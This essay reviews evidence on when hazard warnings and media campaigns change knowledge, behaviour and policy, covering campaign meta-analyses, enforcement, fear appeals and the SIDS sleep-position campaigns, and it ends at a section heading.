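# When Hazard Warnings Changed Behaviour and Policy, and What Else Was Needed

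## What it means for a warning to work, and how one can tell

Hazard information is any message that a product, practice or technology is dangerous, such as a scientific report, an advertising campaign, a label on a bottle or a story on the evening news. Governments, doctors and campaigners issue a great deal of it, generally expecting people who learn of a danger to avoid it. The results vary widely. Between 1998 and 2004 the United States Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a media campaign to keep young people off marijuana. A national evaluation found no improvement in their attitudes or drug use, and some evidence that those who saw more of the campaign were more inclined to try the drug. Yet when American news media covered a dispute over whether children's aspirin was linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness, aspirin use and cases of the disease both fell abruptly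 without any organised campaign. Warning labels came later, and a further, smaller fall followed.

Wakefield, Loken and Hornik (2010) discuss both episodes in their review, *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, and credit the news coverage with only part of the decline in aspirin use. They also report that deaths from sudden infant death syndrome fell by well over half where parents began to lay babies on their backs, and that seat belt use in North Carolina rose from 63% to 80% under a programme that combined publicity with police enforcement. The puzzle is why some of these messages preceded large changes while other, better-funded ones preceded none.

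Most warnings rest on the information deficit model, the assumption that people fail to act on a risk because they lack facts, so that supplying facts will change what they do. According to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, much of the field in the early 1980s tried to bring lay views of risk into line with those of experts, in the belief that behaviour would follow. Later evidence has not supported that belief. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, gathered meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) from health, the environment and other fields, and concluded that programmes aimed at knowledge have negligible effects on behaviour. In one unpublished analysis that they cite, information about vaccines multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.04, where 1.00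 would mean no effect. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, suggested that the model survives partly because scientists' training leads them to believe that the public weighs information as rationally as they do.

Sara Yeo, a co-author of that essay, has since partly defended the model. In a July 2026 commentary, *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, she and Besley argue that the evidence shows only a weak link between textbook knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it. They say that messages about risks, social norms or a person's own ability to act can change beliefs and feelings, which are often associated with behaviour. The weak point in this argument is that an association does not show that changing beliefs or feelings will change behaviour. On knowledge, Albarracín and colleagues point out that some correlations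 with behaviour are larger than the largest effects found in intervention studies, so anyone who relies on correlations may choose a programme that does not work. The dispute is therefore largely about whether to judge messages by changes in beliefs and feelings or by changes in behaviour.

### Four outcomes

A warning can change knowledge (what people know and believe about the hazard), intention (what they plan to do), behaviour (what they do) and policy (what governments or organisations require). A change in one is poor evidence of a change in the next. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment in which people who read a more threatening article scored slightly higher on perceived threat than those who read a milder one (16.86 against 16.53), but their intentions to take precautions were no stronger (57.99 against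 58.12).

Research on vaccination messages shows a similar gap, though a less certain one. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* pooled 29 interventions and found a small increase in perceived risk, of 0.16 standard deviations. The pooled effect on intention was 0.14, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.35, so the messages may have had no effect on intention or a modest one.

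Policy needs its own column because it can change while most people's habits stay the same. It is also the least studied outcome; the systematic review *Using media to impact health policy-making* covered only ten studies.

### Two routes from message to change

A message can change behaviour directly, when a person receives it and then acts differently. It can also work indirectly, by changing public opinion, the law or norms (shared expectations about how people should behave, upheld by approval and disapproval), which then change behaviour even among people who never saw the message. *Using Theory to Design Evaluations of Communication Campaigns* (Hornik and Yanovitzky, 2003) divides the indirect route into a social path, through conversation and example, and an institutional path, through newspapers, legislatures, courts and churches.

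Their main example of the institutional path is drunk driving in the United States. Yanovitzky had found little direct association between news coverage of drunk driving and individuals' beliefs about it. However, coverage was associated with later legislation, and legislation with later falls in drunk driving and deaths. A researcher who only compared people who had seen more of the coverage with people who had seen less would have found little difference and concluded that the coverage had failed. But these are associations over time, and a pressure group could in principle have produced both the headlines and the laws.

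Because warnings can work indirectly, it is harder to say what a warning did "by itself". The information effect is the part of a change that the message alone would have produced, without any new law, price, product or social pressure. If a news story leads to a law and the law stops people driving drunk, the information effect may be close to zero, even though the law would never have passed without the story.

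### A rule for when a person acts

For the direct route, a simple rule shows what a message has to achieve. A person takes a precaution if

(perceived fall in the probability of harm) × (size of the harm) > (cost of the precaution).

Cost here includes time, discomfort and forgone pleasure as well as money. The most similar published theory is the Health Belief Model, a psychological theory which predicts that people who perceive a high risk of harm will act to reduce it. Many studies do find that link, but *Perceived Risk Modifies the Effect of HIV Knowledge on Sexual Risk Behaviors* notes that it is often weaker than expected and sometimes absent or reversed. The rule suggests one reason, which is that action depends on how much people expect the precaution to reduce the risk. Someone who is frightened but thinks the precaution useless expects no reduction. This fits a meta-analysis by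 Sheeran and colleagues (summarised in *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*), which found that raising people's sense of risk had small effects on intention and behaviour, and larger ones when people also came to believe they could do something effective.

A hypothetical case illustrates the rule. A man restores old furniture with a solvent that can injure the lungs. He would count such an injury as a $20,000 loss, and he thinks a water-based product would lower his chance of it by 1 in 1,000 each year, so switching is worth $20 a year to him. The higher price and extra scrubbing would cost him $40 a year, so he keeps the solvent. The true reduction is 3 in 1,000, and a health agency issues a warning with that figure. He may believe it fully, or he may discount it and settle on 1.5 in 1,000.

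| Situation | Yearly gain from switching | Yearly cost of switching | Does he switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | $20 | $40 | No |
| Warning, fully believed | $60 | $40 | Yes |
| Warning, partly believed | $30 | $40 | No |
| Partly believed, plus a tax that adds $15 a year to the cost of the solvent | $30 | $25 | Yes |
| Partly believed, plus a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $200 fine for using the solvent | $50 | $40 | Yes |
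| No warning, but the water-based product now costs him only $10 more | $20 | $10 | Yes |

The message affects how likely people think the harm is, and sometimes how large they think it would be. The tax raises the price of the hazardous product and so narrows the gap in cost. The fine adds an expected penalty of $20 to staying put, and neighbours' disapproval can add a non-monetary penalty. A cheap substitute, meaning a safer action or product that serves the same purpose, lowers the cost of the precaution itself.

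In the third row the man knows more and worries more, but does what he did before. In the fourth row it is hard to divide the credit between the warning and the tax, because the information effect is zero even though the warning was necessary. The partly believed warning does not change his behaviour without the tax, and the tax alone would not change it either, since a gain of $20 does not cover a cost of $25.

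People don't do such calculations when they read a paint tin, and addiction and habit can override them altogether. The rule also leaves out people who act for the sake of others. This omission matters most for a collective-harm hazard, one whose damage is spread over so many people that one person's precaution barely changes their own risk. For such a hazard, the first term is close to zero however severe the harm. A purely self-interested reader can fully believe the warning and still have no reason to act, so the motivation has to come from concern for others, norms and law.

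### Why a fall after a warning proves little

Suppose a warning goes out and deaths fall. The warning's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second of these, which is called the counterfactual. Comparing the year before the warning with the year after means assuming that nothing else would have changed.

Officials are most likely to issue a warning in a bad year, and an exceptionally bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make a warning look more effective than it was. The textbook example concerns a penalty. In 1955, 324 people died on the roads of Connecticut, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days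 on a first offence. The next year 284 people died, and Ribicoff claimed forty lives saved. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross plotted the deaths for 1951 to 1959. The fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise the year before, and barely larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. The high death toll of 1955 had probably prompted the crackdown, so some fall was likely even without it.

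Other factors can also explain a before-and-after difference. Deaths per mile driven were already declining over the long run, presumably because of better roads and medical care. A second law or a safer product may be introduced in the same months. The method of measurement may also change. Campbell and Ross cite a 20% jump in recorded suicides in Prussia between 1882 and 1883, when record-keeping passed from the local police to the national civil service. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that ambiguous evidence gives administrators more control over what people say about their programmes.

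### Designs that do better

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which people or places receive the message. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so the group without the message indicates what would have happened to the other group without it. This is the most trustworthy design for studying the direct route, but it is badly suited to the indirect route because a national news story reaches both groups and a new law binds both. Wakefield and colleagues point out that careful experiments mostly test the direct effects of small campaigns and may miss the effects that a large campaign has through public discussion.

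Trials can also stop too soon. Hornik and Yanovitzky describe a comparison between pupils who received anti-smoking lessons plus a media campaign and pupils who received the lessons alone. In grades four to six, 1% of the first group and 1.6% of the second smoked weekly. By grades ten to twelve, two years after the programme had ended, the figures were 16.5% and 24.1%.

Where nobody can draw lots, researchers often turn to an interrupted time series. They take many measurements before the event, work out the trend, extend it past the event as an estimate of the counterfactual, and ask whether later measurements depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, write the standard model as

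Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX,

where Y is the outcome, T is the time elapsed, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The first two terms are the old trend, β₂ is a sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is a change in slope. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, and allowing only for a sudden change, they estimate a fall of about 11% against the earlier trend. Adjusting for the seasons hardly alters it.

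The design accounts for steady trends, and a long series makes an unusual year easy to spot. The design alone does not rule out a second cause that takes effect at the same time, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention that Italian hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test since 2000. It also needs a clear starting date, which laws have but warnings often lack. Warnings often spread through journals, rumours and newspapers over several years, so it is hard to say when the "before" period ends.

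Comparing places that acted at different times, or did not act at all, helps rule out many coincidences. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) gives the example of new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona. The trend in road deaths changed in both places, while El Paso, Texas, which had no relevant change in its laws, showed no comparable shift around January or July 1982. A rival explanation would have to account for both the timing of the changes in San Diego and Arizona and the absence of one in El Paso.

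High counts of successful campaigns deserve some suspicion, although better-designed studies do not always find smaller effects. *Effective approaches to public engagement with global health topics* cites a review in which 26 of 32 studies of child-survival campaigns reported a change in behaviour. But a 20-month radio campaign in Burkina Faso, one of the most rigorously designed in the field, produced little evidence of behaviour change. Entrenched local beliefs may explain part of the difference.

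### Seven questions to ask of any warning

The decision rule and the evidence on the two routes suggest what to look for when a warning seems to have succeeded or failed.

1. Who bears the harm? With a personal-harm hazard the damage falls mainly on the person who decides whether to take the precaution, or on that person's family, so self-interest is on the side of the message. With a collective-harm hazard it mostly is not.
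2. Is there a cheap substitute? Albarracín and colleagues rank policies that make a behaviour easier to carry out above every other social measure they examined. Some people who ignore a warning about their diet, as *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* notes, may simply be unable to afford a better one.
3. How specific is the instruction? "Do not give this child aspirin" names an act, and "eat sensibly" leaves the reader to work one out. Wakefield and colleagues add that campaigns do better with one-off or occasional acts than with daily habits.
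4. Can other people see who complies? Approval and disapproval need something to attach to.
5. Is there a price or a penalty? Here the reviews pull apart. Albarracín and colleagues place legal sanctions at the bottom of their list of social measures, whereas Wakefield and colleagues regard law enforcement as an important part of successful road safety campaigns. A penalty averaged over many behaviours may behave quite differently from one that drivers expect to meet on the way home.
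6. How many actors must change? A handful of manufacturers can alter a product for millions of buyers, including those who never read the label. When the precaution rests with the buyers, each has to be persuaded separately, and perhaps more than once.
7. Is there a deadline? Someone who accepts a warning can still put off acting on it, year after year, unless a fixed date makes delay costly.

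## How much media campaigns change behaviour on average, and what enforcement adds

Judging whether the change after a particular warning was large requires knowing how much an ordinary campaign changes behaviour. Researchers estimate this with meta-analysis. They set rules for which studies to include, convert each study's result to a common scale, and average the results, giving more weight to more precise studies. They also check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If so, they look for features that distinguish the more effective campaigns from the less effective ones.

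*U.S. health campaign effectiveness* (Snyder and Hamilton, 2000) pooled 48 American health campaigns and found an average correlation of .09 between the campaigns and people's behaviour.

### What a correlation of .09 amounts to

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and here measures how closely exposure to a campaign goes with doing what the campaign recommends. An r of 0 would mean that exposed people behave no differently from anyone else. The square of r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that exposure accounts for. For r = .09 that share is less than 1%, though the effect looks larger when expressed as a number of people.

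If 455 of 1,000 drivers wear seat belts in a town without a seat belt campaign, and 545 of 1,000 do in a similar town with one, the correlation between living in the campaign town and wearing a belt is .09, and the gap is 9 percentage points. Snyder and Hamilton likewise translate their average as roughly 9% more people performing the behaviour after a campaign than before.

The shortcut works when about half of people perform the behaviour. For other cases the conversion takes two steps:

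d = 2r / √(1 − r²), and then change = d × √(p(1 − p)).

Here d is the effect in standard deviations (a measure of spread) and p is the average share of people who perform the behaviour. With r = .09, d is 0.18. If p is one half, the change is 0.18 × 0.5, or 9 percentage points. If only one person in ten performs the behaviour, the change is 0.18 × 0.3, or about 5 percentage points.

Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues used a conversion of this kind in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* (2004), their full report on 48 campaigns, with 168,362 people surveyed in total. They also gave a separate average for each behaviour. The last two columns below show those averages converted with the formula.

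| Behaviour | Average r | Change if about half of people do it | Change if about one in five do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt use | .15 | 15 points | 12 points |
| Oral health | .13 | 13 points | 10 points |
| Drinking less alcohol | .09 | 9 points | 7 points |
| Heart disease prevention | .05 | 5 points | 4 points |
| Smoking | .05 | 5 points | 4 points |
| Breast and cervical cancer screening | .04 | 4 points | 3 points |
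| Sexual behaviour | .04 | 4 points | 3 points |

These averages may be too high. Snyder and colleagues included only studies from refereed journals or scholarly books, and evaluations that find no effect are less likely to be published. Researchers later pooled 63 studies from a literature search up to 2012 and found an average effect of r = .05 for behaviour, about half the earlier figure. The effect on knowledge was .10, so campaigns again affected knowledge more than behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to expect an ordinary campaign to shift a behaviour that about half of people already perform by 5 to 9 percentage points, and a rare one by less.

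Wakefield and colleagues grade the evidence on smoking campaigns as strong, although Snyder and colleagues' figure for smoking is only .05. These findings are compatible, because a large body of studies can establish a small effect. The two reviews disagree on alcohol. Wakefield and colleagues see little evidence that campaigns reduce drinking, apart from drink-driving, and point to unrestricted alcohol marketing and the view of drinking as normal.

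Small effects can still be worth paying for. Snyder and colleagues, quoted by the Communication Initiative, a website on communication for development, argue that their overall average effect of about 8% would mean 8,000 more people behaving more safely in a city of 100,000 targeted adults. The argument is sound where a precaution protects the person who takes it whatever others do, as wearing a seat belt does. It is much weaker where the danger remains unless nearly everyone complies, because a campaign that changes the behaviour of 8% of people then leaves most of the hazard in place.

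### What enforcement seems to add

An enforcement message tells people that the police are enforcing a law and may fine them. Snyder and Hamilton's example is an announcement of random seat belt checks at roadblocks. The Communication Initiative reports from the 2004 paper that campaigns with an enforcement message changed the behaviour of 17% of the population on average. Without one, the average was 5% for campaigns promoting a new behaviour, and 3% both for campaigns to stop an old behaviour and for campaigns to prevent people from taking up a bad habit.

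The threat of fines may not explain why enforced campaigns had three times the average effect of others. Snyder and colleagues found that topic explained more of the variation than any other campaign feature they tested. Seat belt campaigns had the largest average effect, and seat belt laws are a natural subject for enforcement messages. Belts may also be easier to promote than most precautions, because the car already has one, fastening it takes seconds, and there is no addiction to overcome. If most of the enforced campaigns concerned belts, we couldn't tell from the averages whether enforcement or the ease of wearing a belt made the difference.

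A fairer test compares enforced and unenforced campaigns on a single subject. Moore (1989) did this for seat belts and child seats in *A meta-analytic review of mass media campaigns*, sorting campaigns into police enforcement programmes, incentive schemes and messages alone. He concluded that such campaigns worked in general and that some classes of them worked very well, so the topic alone does not determine the result. However, the Center for Transportation Research and Education reported in *Communicating Highway Safety* (2002) that only nine of 24 published evaluations of seat belt media campaigns met minimal standards of method.

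Road accidents are a stricter test, because researchers can count them without relying on what drivers say about themselves. Vaa, Assum and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of information campaigns on behaviour and road accidents*, pooled 72 results on accidents during campaigns, all from evaluations with a control or comparison group. Accidents fell by 8.9% on average, but the average varied widely by type of campaign.

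| Type of campaign | Change in accidents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign alone | +0.9% | −8.6% to +11.7% |
| Campaign with police enforcement | −12.7% | −18.9% to −6.2% |
| Campaign with enforcement and education | −14.2% | −22.0% to −4.9% |
| Local campaign aimed at people individually | −39.3% | −56.0% to −17.4% |

Vaa and colleagues had already corrected these figures for publication bias with a method called trim-and-fill. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If too few fall on the side showing weaker effects, the method adds hypothetical results to fill the gaps and recalculates the average. Across their whole database, it added 13 results. The correction is an informed guess, since nobody knows what the missing evaluations found.

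In the table, campaigns without police enforcement appear to have no effect on accidents, but the intervals are wide. A campaign alone could have cut accidents by as much as 8.6%, so its range overlaps with the weaker end of the range for enforced campaigns. The large figure for local, personally directed campaigns comes from only a few results.

Vaa and colleagues then ran a meta-regression, which estimates the contribution of several campaign features at once. The type of accompanying measure made no substantial difference, but the country did, with Australian and Dutch campaigns standing out. The Australian campaigns mostly used random breath tests and the Dutch ones all used speed enforcement, so the apparent effect of country may include an effect of policing. *Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents* (Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa, 2011) combined 119 results from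 67 studies. After allowing for publication bias, it estimated an average fall in accidents of 9%, with a margin from 6% to 12%. Only some of its analyses suggested that enforcement helped.

Other reviewers are more confident that publicity needs to be combined with other measures. The National Academies' *Public Information and Education in the Promotion of Highway Safety* (2007) concluded that even high-quality programmes rarely change behaviour alone and contribute more alongside law enforcement or community programmes. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV takes a similar view in its *Updated fact sheet Public communication*. These bodies probably relied on many of the same evaluations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

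Legal sanctions rank low in the 2024 review by Albarracín and colleagues, but that review covers many behaviours besides driving, so it does not settle whether policing adds to the effect of road safety publicity. On the roads, publicity with policing probably works better than publicity alone, but the pooled studies cannot show exactly how much better.

Even if enforcement accounted for the whole gap between 17% and 5%, those 12 percentage points would not be an effect of information, because they depend on a law and on police to enforce it. Publicity still matters, since a roadblock cannot deter a driver who has never heard of it. The comparisons above do not show how much, because they include no group with policing but no publicity. The Center for Transportation Research and Education adds that public compliance often declines when enforcement is inconsistent, which suggests that drivers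 respond to policing as well as to advertising.

### Other kinds of help

Many precautions, such as having a mammogram, are not required by law, so campaigns for them need other support. Wakefield and colleagues found moderate evidence that campaigns on cervical screening work when other programmes accompany them, but no evidence that mass media alone work for bowel cancer screening. Further meta-analyses by Snyder and her associates found larger effects when a programme also made the recommended action easier, for instance by distributing condoms as well as promoting them. *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that campaigns play a pivotal role in changing norms and awareness but are one part of the larger programmes needed to change behaviour.

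In *Do National Security Communication Campaigns Work?*, Helmus, Hiatt and Becerra-Ornelas (2022) apply lessons from public health to national security campaigns. They advise planners to include enforcement messages where relevant. The evidence from road safety suggests that how well such messages work depends on the enforcement behind them.

### Why a good campaign can look weak

Some campaigns fail because few people notice them. Snyder and Hamilton describe exposure in campaign communities as mediocre, and found larger effects where more people had seen the messages. If a campaign reaches 40% of a town and does not affect anyone else, a 12.5-point change among the people it reaches is only a 5-point change across the whole town. But more advertising does not guarantee a larger effect, as the heavily broadcast radio campaign in Burkina Faso showed.

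The comparison group can also hide an effect. Snyder and Hamilton found smaller effects where the behaviour was already spreading in the control community. Suppose national news raises seat belt use by 10 points in a town without a campaign, while use rises by 15 points in a town with one. The evaluation would measure a campaign effect of 5 points and leave out the 10 points from the news, although the news was hazard information too. The pooled figures therefore describe what an organised campaign adds to everything else people hear, and are a poor guide to the effect a major scientific report or a year of headlines can have.

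The effect of campaign length is harder to interpret. Snyder and Hamilton found that campaigns of a year or less had larger effects than longer ones, and Vaa and colleagues found the same for road campaigns shorter than about 200 days. Vaa and colleagues suggest that people can absorb only so much on one theme. Another possible explanation is that organisers run long campaigns against stubborn problems, and the difficulty of those problems would then account for the smaller effects.

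There is less evidence on what happens after a campaign ends. Vaa and colleagues had only 14 results for this period, which averaged a 14.8% fall in accidents, with an interval from 23.0% to 0.5%. For smoking, Wakefield and colleagues report that benefits declined when campaigns stopped, as one would expect while cigarette marketing and addiction continue.

Self-reported behaviour may also be unreliable, since people who have just seen a campaign know which answer it favours. Snyder and colleagues included a few physiological measures, which are harder to fake, because Snyder and Hamilton had earlier found no difference in effect size between these and measures of behaviour. That finding is somewhat reassuring, but individual surveys could still be biased. Averages that mix outcomes deserve more suspicion. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Road Safety Mass Media Campaigns* (1993)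 reports an average improvement of 7.56% over 87 campaigns, close to Snyder's figure. But that average combines awareness, knowledge and attitudes with behaviour, so it does not show that 7.56% of drivers changed their behaviour.

### Does it help to frighten people?

Campaigns may have small effects because they are too mild. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) examined this idea using 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. Fear appeals are messages that stress the harm that could come from ignoring their advice. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none. The fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour, taken together, by 0.29 standard deviations. Two tests found no sign of publication bias.

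By the formula above, 0.29 corresponds to r = .14, which is more than the average media campaign achieves, but the two figures are not comparable. In most of the samples, researchers measured the outcome within a day, often by asking people what they thought or intended. Participants in an experiment also have to attend to the message, whereas television viewers can leave the room. The effect on behaviour was less certain than the combined average suggests. For messages that stressed only how severe the harm would be, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.42.

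More fear does not seem to help beyond a certain point. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a margin from −0.34 to 0.24), though a modest gain or loss is possible. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they asked for a lasting change of habit.

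Researchers disagree about whether frightening messages can backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which the messages backfired on average, though they cite an earlier meta-analysis that found negative effects. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that such messages can lead people to avoid the subject or resist the advice, as well as to accept it. Some people could react in the first two ways even if the average effect is positive.

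In both meta-analyses, fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can carry out the advice or that it will protect them. The average effect was between 0.31 and 0.55 with such a statement and between 0.13 and 0.29 without one. In one 1966 experiment that measured behaviour, the effect of fear was 0.36 when the message presented the remedy as having low efficacy and 1.71 when it presented it as highly effective. Mass campaigns seem to be bad at giving people this confidence. In the pooled analysis of 63 studies, the effect was r = .05 for behaviour but only .02 for people's belief in their own ability to act, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

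## When the safe action is free: infant sleep position and contaminated wells

Information came closest to changing behaviour on its own in the cases of infant sleep position and contaminated wells. An ordinary media campaign shifts a common behaviour by perhaps 5 to 9 percentage points. In the United States, the share of babies put to sleep on their fronts fell by 46 points in four years, after doctors and then the government advised against it. No law required the change, and parents had nothing to buy. A few years later, many rural Bangladeshis who learned that their well contained arsenic began to fetch water from other wells.

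### Half a century of the wrong advice

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, is the sudden death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after an autopsy, an examination of the scene and a review of the medical history. According to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*, it is most common between one and four months of age. Nobody knows the cause for certain. The leading hypothesis, reported by Morantz (2005) in *AAP Releases New Guidelines on Preventing SIDS*, is that the brainstem network that rouses a sleeper develops late or abnormally in some babies. Sleeping on the front probably makes it even harder for these babies to wake.

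For decades many experts recommended putting infants to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced this advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain. In 1944 Abramson, a New York pathologist, had noticed that two-thirds of infants who seemed to have suffocated lay face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A short campaign against front sleeping followed. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that only the rubber sheet reduced the oxygen they breathed. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty.

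Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* advised putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. Spock later argued that a baby on its back might choke on vomit and could develop a flattened head. Many other authors repeated these arguments, and some books still recommended front sleeping in 1988. Front sleeping became much more common in several countries over the same period, so parents had probably already changed their habits once on expert advice.

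By 1970 there was enough evidence to question this advice. Two studies had compared babies who died with healthy babies from the same area. Nobody pooled the two studies at the time, but when Gilbert and colleagues later did, the odds of death were 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.5). Several researchers collected data on sleeping position in the 1970s and early 1980s but did not publish them until 1986 or later. One American investigator reported that 85% of SIDS victims lay on their fronts and asserted, without comparison data, that other babies slept the same way.

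The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also made the danger harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, such as better living conditions. While experts recommended front sleeping, these families used it, which made it look safer than it was. After the advice changed, such families switched to back sleeping, and the pooled odds ratio for front against back sleeping rose from 2.95 to 6.91.

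Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the bad advice led to 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe. They call the British calculation crude. It assumes that without the advice, the death rate would have matched the rate in the year after the national campaign, and so attributes the whole difference to sleeping position.

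### The campaigns

The Netherlands began advising parents against front sleeping in 1987. Britain, New Zealand and Australia launched national campaigns in 1991. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in 1992 that infants sleep on their side or back. The National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), a US government research institute, launched the Back to Sleep campaign in 1994 with the Academy and SIDS charities.

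The studies that Gilbert and colleagues reviewed also recorded how healthy babies slept, which gives a rough picture of the change.

| Place | Babies sleeping on their fronts, earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 62% (1980–86) | 5% (1995–96) |
| New Zealand | 43% (1987–88) | 3% (1991–93) |
| Hordaland, Norway | 64% (1987–89) | 5% (1990–95) |
| England | 58% (Avon, 1987–89) | 3% (three regions, 1993–95) |

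The studies used different questions about sleeping position, but that could hardly produce differences this large. SIDS rates fell by 50 to 70% in many countries. In England and Wales they fell by about two-thirds between 1989 and 1993.

Part of the change in England came before the national campaign. In Avon, the county around Bristol, researchers were investigating cot deaths, and local publicity about front sleeping followed. The share of healthy babies sleeping on their fronts fell from 58% to 28% by 1989–90, although the second figure comes from only 64 babies.

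The change is better documented in the United States. For *Factors associated with the transition to nonprone sleep positions of infants*, Willinger and colleagues (1998) interviewed about 1,000 night-time carers each year in a nationally representative telephone survey. The share who usually put their baby down on its front fell from 70% in 1992 to 24% in 1996, while back sleeping rose from 13% to 35% and side sleeping from 15% to 39%. SIDS rates fell by about 38% over the same years, though Willinger and colleagues caution that they cannot prove the change in sleep position caused the decline.

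### How much credit the advice deserves

A rough calculation shows whether the change in sleeping position was large enough to explain the fall in deaths. If front sleeping multiplies a baby's risk by R, and a share p of babies sleep that way, the overall death rate is proportional to

1 + p(R − 1).

Five studies published by 1986 gave a pooled odds ratio of 3.00 for front sleeping compared with all other positions. Because SIDS is rare, the relative risk R is also about 3. With the American shares, the expression falls from 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 2.40 to 1 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.48, a drop of 38%. This matches the observed fall exactly, but partly by luck, since R is uncertain. With the English shares from the table, the same method predicts a drop of about 51%, roughly three-quarters of the fall in England and Wales.

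Results from Tasmania were similar. Dwyer and colleagues recorded babies' usual sleep position at one month old, before any of the deaths they studied, so bereavement could not affect parents' recall. The change in position explained about 70% of the decline in SIDS there, but this estimate is imprecise because the cohort had only 37 SIDS deaths by 1995, according to Gilbert and colleagues.

The American campaign deserves less credit than the advice as a whole, because the Academy had issued its advice two years earlier. The timing of the deaths still suggests that the campaign helped. NICHD's *Reduction in SIDS Deaths Helps Bring Low Infant Mortality* reports falls of 12% in 1994 and 18.5% in 1995, the largest on record, which implies a fall of only a few per cent in 1993. However, the Academy's advice may have taken a year or two to reach most parents. The telephone survey began only in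 1992, so it cannot show whether front sleeping was already declining before then.

Changes in diagnosis make the later figures harder to interpret. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), a statement from the Academy, acknowledged that some of the recent decline might have occurred because deaths were being classified under other causes. Its successor, *SIDS and Other Sleep-Related Infant Deaths* (2011), noted that SIDS had levelled off while deaths recorded as suffocation or as ill-defined had risen. By 2022, only 1,529 of about 3,700 sudden unexpected infant deaths in the United States were classified as SIDS, according to *Awareness Regarding an Infant's Sleep Environment and Safe Sleep Practices*.

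The combined total for SIDS, accidental suffocation in bed and unknown causes stays the same when a death moves from one of these labels to another. *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* (Riehle-Colarusso and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives this total as 154.6 per 100,000 births in 1990, 93.9 in 1999 (a fall of 39%) and 92.9 in 2020. The improvement of the 1990s was therefore real, but much of the later decline in SIDS was probably due to relabelling.

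Babies were also generally becoming healthier. Goldstein and colleagues analysed American infant deaths from 1983 to 2012 and, as Sleep Review reported, regard the campaign as one of several causes of the decline. Smoking in pregnancy fell from 16% in 1987 to 10% in 2011, breastfeeding increased, and the use of steroids to prevent breathing trouble in newborns tripled at about the time the campaign began. These trends probably contributed, but most were too gradual to explain a sudden drop. In 1995 SIDS fell by 18.5%, while infant mortality overall fell by 6%.

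The strongest evidence for the advice is that deaths fell steeply in country after country, even though the campaigns began in different years. Finland, which had a low rate of SIDS, ran no national campaign. Its clinics gradually began recommending back sleeping from the 1990s, and some still recommended side sleeping in the early 2000s. This suggests that campaigns change practice faster than doctors' advice alone, though Finland's low rate also gave it less reason to hurry.

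### Families who changed more slowly

In the American survey, the odds of front sleeping were 2.3 times as high for the babies of Black mothers as for others. In 1996, about 43% of Black infants still slept on their fronts, compared with 24% of infants overall. Mothers with an older child were also more likely to put their babies to sleep on their fronts, perhaps because they had done so with their first child.

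NICHD's *SIDS Rate Drops as More Babies are Placed to Sleep* describes a study of 394 mothers in Washington, D.C., that helps explain the gap. Front sleeping was more common in poorer families, in homes where a grandmother lived, and among mothers who had seen hospital nurses lay babies on their fronts. Even among mothers who had planned to use the side or back, about a third had put the baby on its front by a second interview, three to seven months after the birth. The most common reason they gave was the baby's comfort.

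### Why this change needed no law

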